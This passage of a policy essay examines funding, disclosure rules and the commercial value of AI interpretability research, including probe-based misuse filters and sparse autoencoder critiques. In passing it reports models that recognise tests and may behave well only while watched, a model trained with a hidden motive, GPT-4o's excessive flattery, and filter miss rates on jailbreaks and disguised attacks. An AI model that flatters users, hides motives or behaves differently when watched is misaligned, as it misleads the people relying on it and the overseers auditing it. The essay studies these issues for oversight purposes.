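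Other defence grants support similar-sounding research. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million project shared by several universities, with up to $1.4 million going to the University of Maryland. The researchers want to combine machine learning with logical rules so that AI systems can explain how they reach their conclusions. DARPA's CLARA programme, which pays up to $2 million per award over two years, has a similar purpose (Granted AI). Both require or promise open-source software. But they aim to build new kinds of AI that are easier to understand, and we would learn little from them about the language models people already use.

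Some public money does go directly to tools for studying such models. In 2024 the NSF awarded about $9 million to Northeastern University for Bau's National Deep Inference Fabric, more than AI Forge is likely to give any single project. Other funders support interpretability as one part of AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute began its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and several partners, for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research that year and listed interpretability among many eligible subjects. Counting either of these two totals as interpretability funding would greatly overstate the amount.

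Companies can also pay for independent work. Mace AI (2026) announced in October that it would fund a doctoral student in a University of Virginia laboratory that studies interpretability and AI safety. The fellowship covers one academic year and may be renewed. The company's chief scientist, Greg Frank, values university research partly because others can inspect and verify the methods. The announcement doesn't give the amount. One fellowship can't do much for the field, but it shows that even a company with products to sell may want research it doesn't control.

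### Requiring companies to disclose their methods

Amodei proposes a much cheaper measure for governments, a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposes requiring the tests themselves, because the methods are so new that nobody knows what such a law should require. Disclosure would let companies learn from each other and let everyone see which of them behave responsibly, which Amodei hopes would start a "race to the top".

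California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new model. It doesn't specifically require interpretability work, so a developer that never looks inside its models can comply by describing the other tests it runs.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes into more detail about safety testing, but signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter send their reports on each model to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only if this is needed to deal with the risks. European officials may therefore learn things about a company's methods that outside researchers don't.

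A disclosure rule can reveal that a company relies on a weak test, but it doesn't pay anyone to invent a better one. It might even discourage companies from using interpretability, if they expect criticism for the tools they describe but not for failing to try others. The Federation's memo supports disclosure but expresses doubt that it would provide enough information to rank companies. Disclosure could still help funders. If several companies reported relying on the same kind of probe, an agency would have a good reason to pay independent researchers to test it.

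### Slow grants and departing researchers

Public funding can take so long that the research is out of date before it starts. Granted AI says that ordinary DARPA and NSF programmes take months to go from a call for proposals to an award, and then can't easily change which teams they fund. AI Forge is meant to avoid this by vetting universities in advance and choosing new projects about every six months. But the home page still listed no awards 16 months after the Action Plan. Anthropic's interpretability team now aims for work that can help within 6 to 18 months, so it could finish a project in the time the government took to set up a programme.

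Public funding stops the secret race only if developers would rather wait for the free result. If they can have their own version two years earlier, they will probably still race, and the grant will pay for something they already know. Universities and the public would still benefit from the published version, but the developers' duplicate spending would continue.

This suggests that governments should avoid competing with companies on speed. They could fund slower work that companies have less reason to do, such as repeating published experiments on other models, maintaining shared tools or studying why networks develop features at all. They could also make small grants quickly. Testing the released NLA tools cost far less than developing them, and the tests were most useful while people were deciding how much to trust the tools.

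Universities also have trouble keeping staff, since AI companies can offer higher pay and better models to work on. When a funder pays for a student's training and the student leaves for a company, the company may get most of the benefit, though any findings and code the student published remain available. Departures do more harm to software maintenance, because the person who leaves may be the only one who understands the software. Long-term positions for engineers would help more than another round of one-year projects.

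AI Forge narrows the pool of researchers further. Lead researchers and their deputies must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign participants need approval. Such rules are common in defence research, but they exclude some people who might otherwise choose a university over a company.

### Whether taxpayers would be subsidising AI companies

Companies would receive a large share of the benefit from publicly funded interpretability research. In the three-developer example, they pay nothing and gain $12 million of the free result's $21 million value. DARPA advertises this benefit to them, saying AI Forge lets AI companies "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent". Taxpayers may reasonably ask why some of the world's richest companies need this help.

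One answer is that the public still benefits. The customers in the example gain $9 million from a $5 million grant, and safer models would also protect people who aren't customers. The developers' gains don't reduce these benefits. If the government refused to fund the project because companies would profit, everyone else would lose out too.

That answer holds only if the research would not have happened otherwise. Anthropic paid for its early interpretability work and published it anyway, so a grant for that work would have saved the company money without adding to what the public learned. Funders therefore have to ask what companies would do without them, and companies have an incentive to understate how much they would do.

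Governments could also ask companies to contribute. The developers in the example could pay the entire $5 million between them and still gain $7 million. Companies might pay a fee, or provide computing time and access to their models. Access is probably worth more than money to a researcher who wants to study Claude, since no grant can buy it without Anthropic's consent. But if the companies also choose the questions, they may favor ones that help their products over ones that might embarrass them. DARPA has reserved the choice of projects for a governing council, but companies helped set the questions that applicants must answer.

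### Whether interpretability deserves priority

A government that funds interpretability has less to spend on other ways of making AI safe. The Federation's memo accepts that the field remains difficult and has sceptics. It recommends that a safety strategy also include rigorous testing and methods for controlling models that nobody fully understands. Amodei estimates that interpretability may need 5 to 10 years to become reliable, which could be a reason to speed up the research or to invest in something that will be ready sooner.

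Supporters can reply that interpretability might fix weaknesses in the alternatives. A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude often recognised when it was being tested. Control methods also need a way to detect when a model is doing something wrong. Even an imperfect tool that reads activations could make both testing and control more effective.

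Investors pay for interpretability tools that could earn a return, but much of what the public needs from interpretability will never earn one. No investor is likely to profit from showing that a popular method gives false explanations, although a government deciding whether to trust that method would need to know. The case for public funding is still harder to make because Goodfire has its investors and the largest developers have their own teams, so an extra public dollar might achieve more in a neglected field.

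DARPA's projects fill only part of this gap, because they are meant to help military and intelligence staff understand the systems they use. A good method for explaining decisions could also help a hospital or a bank, especially if the code is free. But nobody in the programme has the job of checking whether a chatbot misleads its customers. DARPA argues that research without a commercial payoff goes unfunded, and that argument applies just as well to this kind of checking.

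## Does understanding a model's internals make it a better product?

Nobody knows how commercially valuable interpretability research is, and two reasons for withholding results depend on the answer. If understanding a model helps a company improve it, publishing could give away a commercial advantage and speed up AI development by helping rivals build more capable models. If it doesn't help, the company loses little by publishing and probably won't speed up AI development.

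If a result in the three-developer example brought half the direct gains and took half as much business from rivals, a secret project would lose $1 million even when rivals did no interpretability research. No developer would start one for profit, so governments, donors or companies with other motives would have to pay for the research.

The answer also depends on what counts as understanding. A company can train a probe on its model's activations to recognise harmful requests without knowing how the model represents harm or uses that information. Most of the measured gains so far come from reading activations in this limited way.

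### Fewer hallucinations

When Goodfire announced $150 million in funding, it said it had halved a language model's hallucinations by using interpretability in training. *Features as Rewards*, a paper by Goodfire's own researchers Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), gives the details. They asked Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model for long factual answers about subjects such as biology, law and history.

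Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them with a web search. The researchers then trained one probe to locate claims and another to estimate whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Two more probes, running on a frozen copy of Gemma, scored the withdrawals and corrections, and training rewarded Gemma for high scores.

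The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. For every 100 false claims the original model makes, 42 remain. Only 10 of the other 58 disappear because the trained model makes fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 disappear because corrections appear in Gemma's answer while it is still writing, which seems to make it more careful. Gemma withdraws or corrects the remaining 13. The system generates 32 possible responses to each suspicious claim and uses the probes to choose one. A customer who ran the trained model without the rest of the system would still get about 90 false claims.

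Even without the training, hallucinations fell by roughly 31% when the researchers attached the probes to the original Gemma and inserted its corrections into the answers.

Some of the improvement may come from making fewer claims. With corrections inserted, Gemma's answers averaged 59.1 claims, 7% fewer than the original model's 63.6. Without them, the trained model made about as many claims as the original and did about as well on most standard tests, though its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

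The clearest commercial gain was cheaper training. Prasad and colleagues estimate that paying Gemini to grade the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800. They didn't train a version with Gemini as the grader, so it isn't known how much quality the cheaper method gives up. They did test having Gemma grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. When each method chose the best of 256 corrections, the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

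A small model checking its own work is a weak baseline. A fairer comparison would be a separate text classifier trained on the same Gemini judgements, or the original Gemma with access to a search engine. Gemini also judged the final results, so the probes may have learned to repeat its mistakes. The researchers checked many of the judgements by hand, but the 58% figure is still Goodfire's own measurement.

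### Probes as misuse filters

AI companies also want to stop people from using their models to make weapons or attack computer systems. They can have a second language model read every conversation, but this takes a lot of computation. A probe needs far less because it uses activations the first model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

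Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic first built a filter from two language models. A small model read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, which made the final decision. This filter used 27.8% as much compute as an older Anthropic filter. The team then replaced the small model with a probe and combined the probe's score with Haiku's in the final decision, which reduced the figure to 3.5%.

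Most of that saving came from removing the small model, which accounted for about 77% of the pair's cost. That alone lowers the cost from 27.8 to 6.4. The probe also forwarded only about 5.5% of exchanges, which lowers it further to about 3.5. The new filter did refuse slightly more requests, though, at 50 in every 100,000 compared with 36.

Anthropic also describes the new filter as its most robust. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the pair of language models. These counts of weaknesses are too small to show an improvement, because testers would have found only one or two in 198,000 attempts even if the new filter were no better than the pair.

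There is better evidence that the activations contain something the text doesn't easily reveal. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain harmful information, the probe did better than the small language model and almost as well as the Haiku filter. The probe and Haiku together did best, and their errors overlapped less than those of the two language models, which suggests that the probe picks up different warning signs. But the probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions.

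Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison for requests to help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from ordinary security work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes trained on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini models that were only instructed to classify each request.

| Google's own test | Simple probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as filter |
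|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks that another model disguised | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
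| Weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so one dangerous request barely affects the score when the prompt also contains hundreds of thousands of harmless words. The chosen probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare.

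Suppose 100 of every million requests are short attacks. At the rates in the table, the chosen probe would catch about 91 of them but raise about 7,000 false alarms. Google could not reasonably block all of those users, so the probe works best as a first check. When Flash checked only the 8% of requests with the least certain probe scores, the two together had a lower error than either alone. Another setting of the combination had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the exact ranking may change with more data. The difference in cost is much more certain, because the probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash.

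These estimates leave out the work of capturing, storing and moving activations, so *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, an August 2026 audit of similar detectors, treats a near-zero estimate for a probe as a lower bound. The low estimates also apply only to text that the monitored model has already processed.

Google says its findings informed misuse probes that now run in Gemini. Anthropic tested its filter for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each company measured its own costs and errors, although outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, attacked versions of Anthropic's system. A company that sells AI clearly benefits from a cheaper filter, but it is hard to see how a weapons filter would help anyone build a more capable model. These probes therefore support the case for commercial advantage much more than the fear of spillovers.

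### Finding the cause of a fault

Probes detect a problem that a company has already defined. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) is supposed to help when nobody knows what is wrong, as when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in other languages.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five of these conversations, in which Claude switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In all five, the right language appeared early in the tool's descriptions, and other foreign languages hardly appeared. In the Russian conversation, Russian appeared in the descriptions before the user's text reached the word "vodka", an obvious possible trigger, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". They began to suspect that Claude was guessing at the user's "real" native language, which led them to the mismatched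 translations in its training data.

This is a gain for the product because Anthropic traced the fault during development. The account omits how long the search took and whether the team could have found the examples without the tool. One alternative is a program that lists every training example whose prompt and answer are in different languages. An engineer who saw Claude answer an English question in Russian might well have tried that first. The tool suggested a more precise cause and may have saved time, but one case without a comparison can't show how much.

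Anthropic's experiment with a hidden motive is more informative because it compared auditors with and without the NLA. Auditors with the NLA did much better, even when the others had different interpretability tools, but still failed in at least 85% of their attempts. Anthropic also designed the test and built the NLA.

The NLA takes too much compute for routine monitoring. Anthropic says the tool generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. For now, it can help a developer investigate a few puzzling conversations.

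### Induction heads and new architectures

People who worry about spillovers most often point to induction heads, which Anthropic researchers described in 2021 and 2022. Most language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to draw information from earlier words. An induction head continues repeated text. If "Dr Okafor" appears in a document and "Dr" appears again later, the head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. It relies on an earlier head that labels each word with the word before it, which lets the induction head find the word labelled "Dr" and copy it.

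Some researchers were trying to replace attention at the time, because the computation it requires grows with the square of a text's length. State space models read a text while updating a summary of fixed size, which takes less computation but makes it harder to recall an exact word from much earlier. In late 2022, a group led from Stanford studied this weakness with a small test based on induction heads, and existing state space models did badly on it. The group's new design, H3, matched attention on the test by using one part that stored recent words and another that compared them with later ones.

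The gains on real text were smaller. The group measured perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. At 125 million parameters, H3 came within 0.4 points of a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by 1 point, and larger hybrids generated text up to 2.4 times as fast. A few months later, tests inspired by interpretability were also used to design another architecture, Hyena, which reportedly matched a transformer with 20% less training compute on texts of about 2,000 tokens.

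Neither design became a standard, but H3 had an influential successor, Mamba, published in December 2023. Mamba simplified H3's structure, and its designers again used an induction-head test. AI21, Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that mix Mamba layers with attention. Outsiders can't tell whether the leading companies' closed models use anything similar.

The spillover was therefore real, though it is hard to say how much of it came from interpretability. Researchers had used tests of simple recall since at least 2016, so the H3 group might have found the same weakness without Anthropic's work. The group needed only a published description of the mechanism, so withholding the code would not have prevented the spillover.

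Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, disputes the claim that the field has never improved a model. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he says the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, namely H3 and a later design called BASED. He also cites work from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image affected a network's answer and used it to find a record-setting image classifier.

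He also says that all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and he counts informal analysis as interpretability. Under that definition, interpretability is almost certain to improve products, because any engineer who studies a model before changing it is doing interpretability. A company that feared spillovers would also find them much harder to prevent, since it would have to keep nearly all its engineering secret. The narrower question is whether specialised interpretability tools work better than the methods engineers would use anyway.

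### When simpler methods do as well

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published discouraging results on sparse autoencoders, which it had spent years developing. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests and tested them on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected classifiers built from a few recognisable features to handle these jailbreaks better than ordinary probes, which might rely on accidental patterns in that data.

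The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't learn the training examples. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it was given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so the autoencoder had apparently lost some of the information the probe needed. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

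This result is evidence that a company can use activations without first breaking them down into meaningful concepts. It doesn't undermine the case for looking inside models, since the winning probe also reads activations.

The autoencoders did help find a flaw in the data. Their features showed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a classifier could have scored well without learning anything about harm. Smith and colleagues fixed the data. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods gave similar results for this kind of debugging too. In a blog post about the same project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team, which had wanted the autoencoders to do better, recalls that promising results for them kept disappearing once it looked hard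 for a strong alternative.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether the usual scores for these tools are meaningful. Its first test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Four types of autoencoder reproduced the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones.

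They then trained autoencoders on real models while holding some of each autoencoder's parts at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how easily a language model could interpret their features, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to a model.

The restricted autoencoders could still learn something. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular concept, but turning it by 37 degrees can raise its cosine similarity with that concept to 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. The results from Korznikov and colleagues therefore don't prove that sparse autoencoders learn nothing useful, but they do show that a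 seller can't establish a tool's value by quoting one of these scores without a random baseline for comparison.

Researchers still disagree about steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. On the AxBench benchmark, simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders. The Stanford web page *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a newer paper that claims the opposite.

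Google DeepMind's interpretability team now tries simple methods first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains the team's change of direction, lists prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and recommends new or complicated methods only if these fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic, where researchers studying how Claude behaves when it recognises that it is being tested found that simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

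Companies can sometimes fix a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively. Potts points out that people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and that OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a feature or a circuit. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no convincing example of interpretability making AI safer. The misuse probes at Google and Anthropic are better examples than any he had then, though they are among the simplest tools in the field.

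### Explaining a loan decision

US law requires lenders to explain rejections, as Amodei assumes in his mortgage example, but the explanation can be limited. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules (Regulation B), a lender must give the specific principal reasons for turning someone down. Those reasons must have affected the decision, and the lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary, however, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough.

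European law requires somewhat more. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the customer how the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

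A lender can often find out why a model rejected an applicant without looking inside the model. Suppose a language model rejects an applicant who earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,200 of it to other lenders. The lender runs the application again with smaller payments, and the model approves it once they fall below $1,800. The lender can then accurately give "debt payments too high for income" as the reason. The lender can run this test on a closed model as well as an open one.

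Varying the details of an application works less well when it includes 200 pages of bank statements. There may be too many to test, and the model might react to one the lender never thought to change, such as a shop that mostly serves one ethnic group. Asking the model for its reasons isn't reliable either. Claude never mentioned the reward that made it choose even numbers. An interpretability tool that could find hidden reasons would be valuable to lenders and to regulators looking for discrimination.

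Current tools can't reliably show why a model rejected a loan applicant. The NLA's descriptions often contain invented details, and a lender that copied one of those details into a rejection letter would give the applicant a false reason. A probe might show that the model's activations encode the applicant's age, but not whether age affected the decision. To test that, the lender would have to change the part of the activations that represents age, without changing anything else, and see whether the decision changed. The NLA team tried a similar edit on a rhyme, and it worked about half the time.

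Banks can also use a scorecard, which adds points for income, debts and payment history and needs no interpretability tools. A language model would have to predict repayment much more accurately than a scorecard to justify the extra legal risk. None of the partners that Goodfire named in its February 2026 announcement is a lender. Amodei's prediction may still come true, but the law gives companies less reason to buy interpretability tools than his example suggests.

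### What would settle the question

A fair trial would give two teams the same model, the same labelled examples and the same budget. One team could read the model's activations, and the other could use anything else that works, including trained text classifiers and web searches. The budget would cover the cost of running each method, because a technique that is cheap to develop can be expensive to use on every conversation. Outsiders would choose the test questions and grade the answers without knowing which team had produced them.

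For hallucinations, the graders should count true claims as well as false ones, so that neither team could win by making the model say less. It would also help to include a third team with a partly random interpretability tool, as in the test of sparse autoencoders. If that team did as well as the first, the tool's explanations could not be the reason for the first team's success.

The organisers of a debugging trial could hide faults in the training data, such as answers in the wrong language. Both teams could search the data, as a company's engineers can, and the organisers would compare how long each took to find the cause. This would answer the question that Anthropic's Russian example leaves open.

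Very rare failures are harder to study. Anthropic's testers found about 5 serious weaknesses per million attempts on the filter with a probe and about 9 per million on the one without. To have an 80% chance of confirming that difference, a trial would need nearly 8 million attempts on each filter, about 40 times as many as the new one received. Testing filters on difficult attacks that they often miss would take far fewer attempts. Google's probe missed 42% of the disguised attacks and Flash missed 21%, and a trial could reliably detect a gap that large with fewer than 100 attacks per filter. Anyone with enough computing power could run such trials on open-weight models now.

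## What companies publish and withhold under competition

If interpretability gave a company an important commercial advantage, the company would have a reason to keep its results from rivals. The largest developers publish many of their methods and give away tools for open-weight models, but they keep private the tools they use to interpret their commercial models. Current and former Google DeepMind staff also say the company has held back other AI research for competitive reasons.

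### What each developer has released

In March 2025, Anthropic described circuit tracing and published ten studies of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of its leading models, produces its answers. It released code nine weeks later. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits two members of the company's fellowship programme with writing the library, which works on open-weight models such as Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Code written for Claude would not run on these models, so some delay was probably unavoidable.

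Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from July 2026, lists words for concepts that a model is using but hasn't written down. Neuronpedia gives the example of asking a Qwen model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens shows "spiders" as the top entry. Researchers have to fit a lens to each model separately, and Anthropic released a library for doing so. Within days of the launch, Neuronpedia offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

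Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate what part of a model computes, so researchers can follow how one feature leads to another. DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to make these tools and trained over a trillion parameters in total, which no university group could easily afford. It published a technical report and a tutorial with the tools.

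OpenAI announced in 2024 that it had found 16 million features in GPT-4, a few weeks after Anthropic reported a similar result for Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI released a paper, code, and autoencoders for GPT-2, a much older open-weight model. It took a different approach in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), training small models from scratch while forcing most of their weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

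OpenAI released *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) with the models studied in the paper, their circuits and code for displaying them. In one test, a model had to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers found a tiny circuit that stores the opening mark and copies it at the end, and this circuit still worked when they removed the rest of the model. OpenAI acknowledges that these models are much smaller than the leading ones. A few weeks later, it published *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), which describes a method for investigating harmful answers.

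Alibaba released Qwen-Scope in spring 2026, with 14 sets of sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models. The table sorts these releases by the six levels of sharing, with the finding and the method in one column and the two levels that concern closed models in another.

| Release | Findings and method | Code | Tools for open-weight models | Tools for its closed models, or access to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
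| OpenAI, GPT-4 features (2024) | Published | With the paper | GPT-2 | No |
| Goodfire, Llama autoencoders (January 2025) | Short description | Notebooks that relied on Ember | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Has no leading model of its own |
| Anthropic, circuit tracing (March 2025) | Published | Nine weeks later | Began with Google's tools for Gemma 2 | No |
| OpenAI, sparse circuits (November 2025) | Published | With the paper | The small sparse models themselves | No |
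| Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Technical report | Tutorial | All sizes of Gemma 3 | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen-Scope (spring 2026) | Technical report | Announcement lists only weights | Seven Qwen models | No |
| Anthropic, Jacobian lens (July 2026) | Published | Within days of the launch | 36 models, through Neuronpedia | No |

Meta is missing from the table because its main contribution has been the Llama models. Goodfire, Anthropic's fellows and the independent researchers behind a set of autoencoders called Llama Scope all built tools for them. Meta also published fast code, originally written for its other research, for the kind of calculation these tools need.

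None of the releases in the table lets outsiders read the activations of a closed model. Google's announcement says its Gemma Scope 2 tools are for Gemma 3, but InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) described them as made for Gemini 3, which is closed.

It is hard to infer a company's motive from its decision to withhold a natural language autoencoder for its own product. The autoencoder contains a copy of the model it is used to interpret, so even a company that saw no commercial value in interpretability would keep it private.

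### What the open releases leave out

Even interpretability tools for open-weight models can be hard to reproduce. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the training data for both versions of Gemma Scope and for Qwen-Scope as proprietary. Outsiders can use these tools but can't retrain them to check whether the same features appear. The paper presents autoencoders trained on a public dataset for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, which are closer to what people use. Qwen-Scope mostly covers the versions before instruction tuning.

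*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the Qwen team discarded extremely large activations before training its sparse autoencoders but didn't specify the cut-off. Reconstruction scores depend on squared distances, so an activation 100 times as long as a typical one can count as much as 10,000 typical ones. Outsiders who choose a different cut-off may therefore get a very different score for the same autoencoder.

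In other ways Alibaba was surprisingly open. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents the autoencoders as tools for improving models and explains how the Qwen team used them against two faults. In one, which resembles the fault Anthropic found in Claude, a Qwen model sometimes slipped into Chinese while answering in English. The team ranked the features active in one such answer, found a strong one for Chinese text, and got a fully English answer by suppressing it. To reduce the problem permanently, the team added a penalty during training for activating features of the wrong language.

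The other fault was endless repetition, which is so rare that reinforcement learning hardly ever produces an example to correct. The team amplified features linked to repetition to make the model repeat itself, then used those answers to train it not to.

Alibaba Cloud also claims that its features helped it generate training data about 15 times as efficiently as older methods did. These are the company's own results. Penalising features in training is close to what Goodfire's critics warned about. A rival could still try all of this on its own models.

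Alibaba probably risks less by publishing than Anthropic would. It gives away the Qwen models that these tools analyze, and it sells computing power to people who run them, so a better understanding of Qwen may bring Alibaba customers. In its announcement, the company invites users to share new applications.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the story. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit,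 or results that made Gemini look worse than other models.

One current Google researcher could not imagine the company today publishing its 2017 paper introducing the transformer, which OpenAI and others later used to build their language models. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a former researcher who thought the company now cared less about "getting research results out for the general public good".

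Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This fits less well with a purely competitive motive, since publishing the work would have embarrassed a rival. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, or similar papers about Gemini in return.

DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). DeepMind did not deny the embargo in that reply.

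None of these accounts mentions an interpretability paper, and there is no public evidence that the embargo delayed one. At least one piece of DeepMind's interpretability work probably avoided the embargo. In August 2025, DeepMind's researchers published details of how they had programmed cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic had used for circuit tracing in a paper published on 27 March. If DeepMind's researchers started after reading that paper, they finished and published the work in less than five months.

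DeepMind has also published disappointing interpretability results in its paper on misuse probes and its work on sparse autoencoders, but neither made Gemini look worse than a competitor's model. A study showing that Gemini's explanations leave out the real reasons for its answers more often than Claude's do would be a better test of the policy, and outsiders can't know whether DeepMind has ever done one.

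Companies may also delay the papers they do publish. The probe paper, published in 2026, studied a model from mid-2025. An embargo could explain that gap, but so could the time needed to run experiments and write them up.

### What a company gets back

Companies that publish must expect some benefit that makes up for helping their rivals. This benefit is r in the three-developer example. The best-documented benefit is free labour. By August 2025, people had used Neuronpedia to make over 7,000 circuit-tracing diagrams. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote its own version of the circuit-tracing software and a program that trains cross-layer transcoders on relatively few chips. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a better Jacobian lens in October 2026, three months after the original. Anthropic can use all of these improvements.

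Google has also benefited. DeepMind says the training technique used for Gemma Scope 2 fixed flaws that researchers had found in the first version. It also lists studies that used the first version to investigate hallucinations, uncover secret information stored in a model and train safer models. Google could try the same ideas on Gemini. But outsiders choose their own questions and mostly work with small models, so a company can't rely on them to solve its most urgent problems.

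Publishing also improves a company's reputation. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* credited DeepMind with the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. DeepMind had made the same claim in its announcement, adding "to our knowledge". A company can even get more credit than it deserves. InfoQ's mistake might lead readers to think that Google had opened up the model it sells.

By publishing, a company may also hope to influence regulation. Officials can only require or recommend tests they have heard of, and a widely used method is an obvious choice for a standard. Anthropic's announcement of its circuit-tracing library mentions Amodei's essay, in which he asks governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability. Such a law would suit a company that already has work to show. Examples of releases that have changed a rule are harder to find.

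Finally, published tools help companies find staff. People can practise with the tools before they are hired, and companies can see what they produce. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) advertises a paid fellowship in which Nanda supervises newcomers, many of whom have had no research experience. The two fellows who wrote Anthropic's circuit-tracing library gave the company a useful product and showed it what they could do.

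### Whether the embargo drove researchers away

If the chance to publish attracts researchers, restricting publication should make them harder to hire and keep. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British data company, that seem to fit this. In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 people joined DeepMind's research and advanced engineering staff for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about 2 to 1. DeepMind's share of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% by 2025–26.

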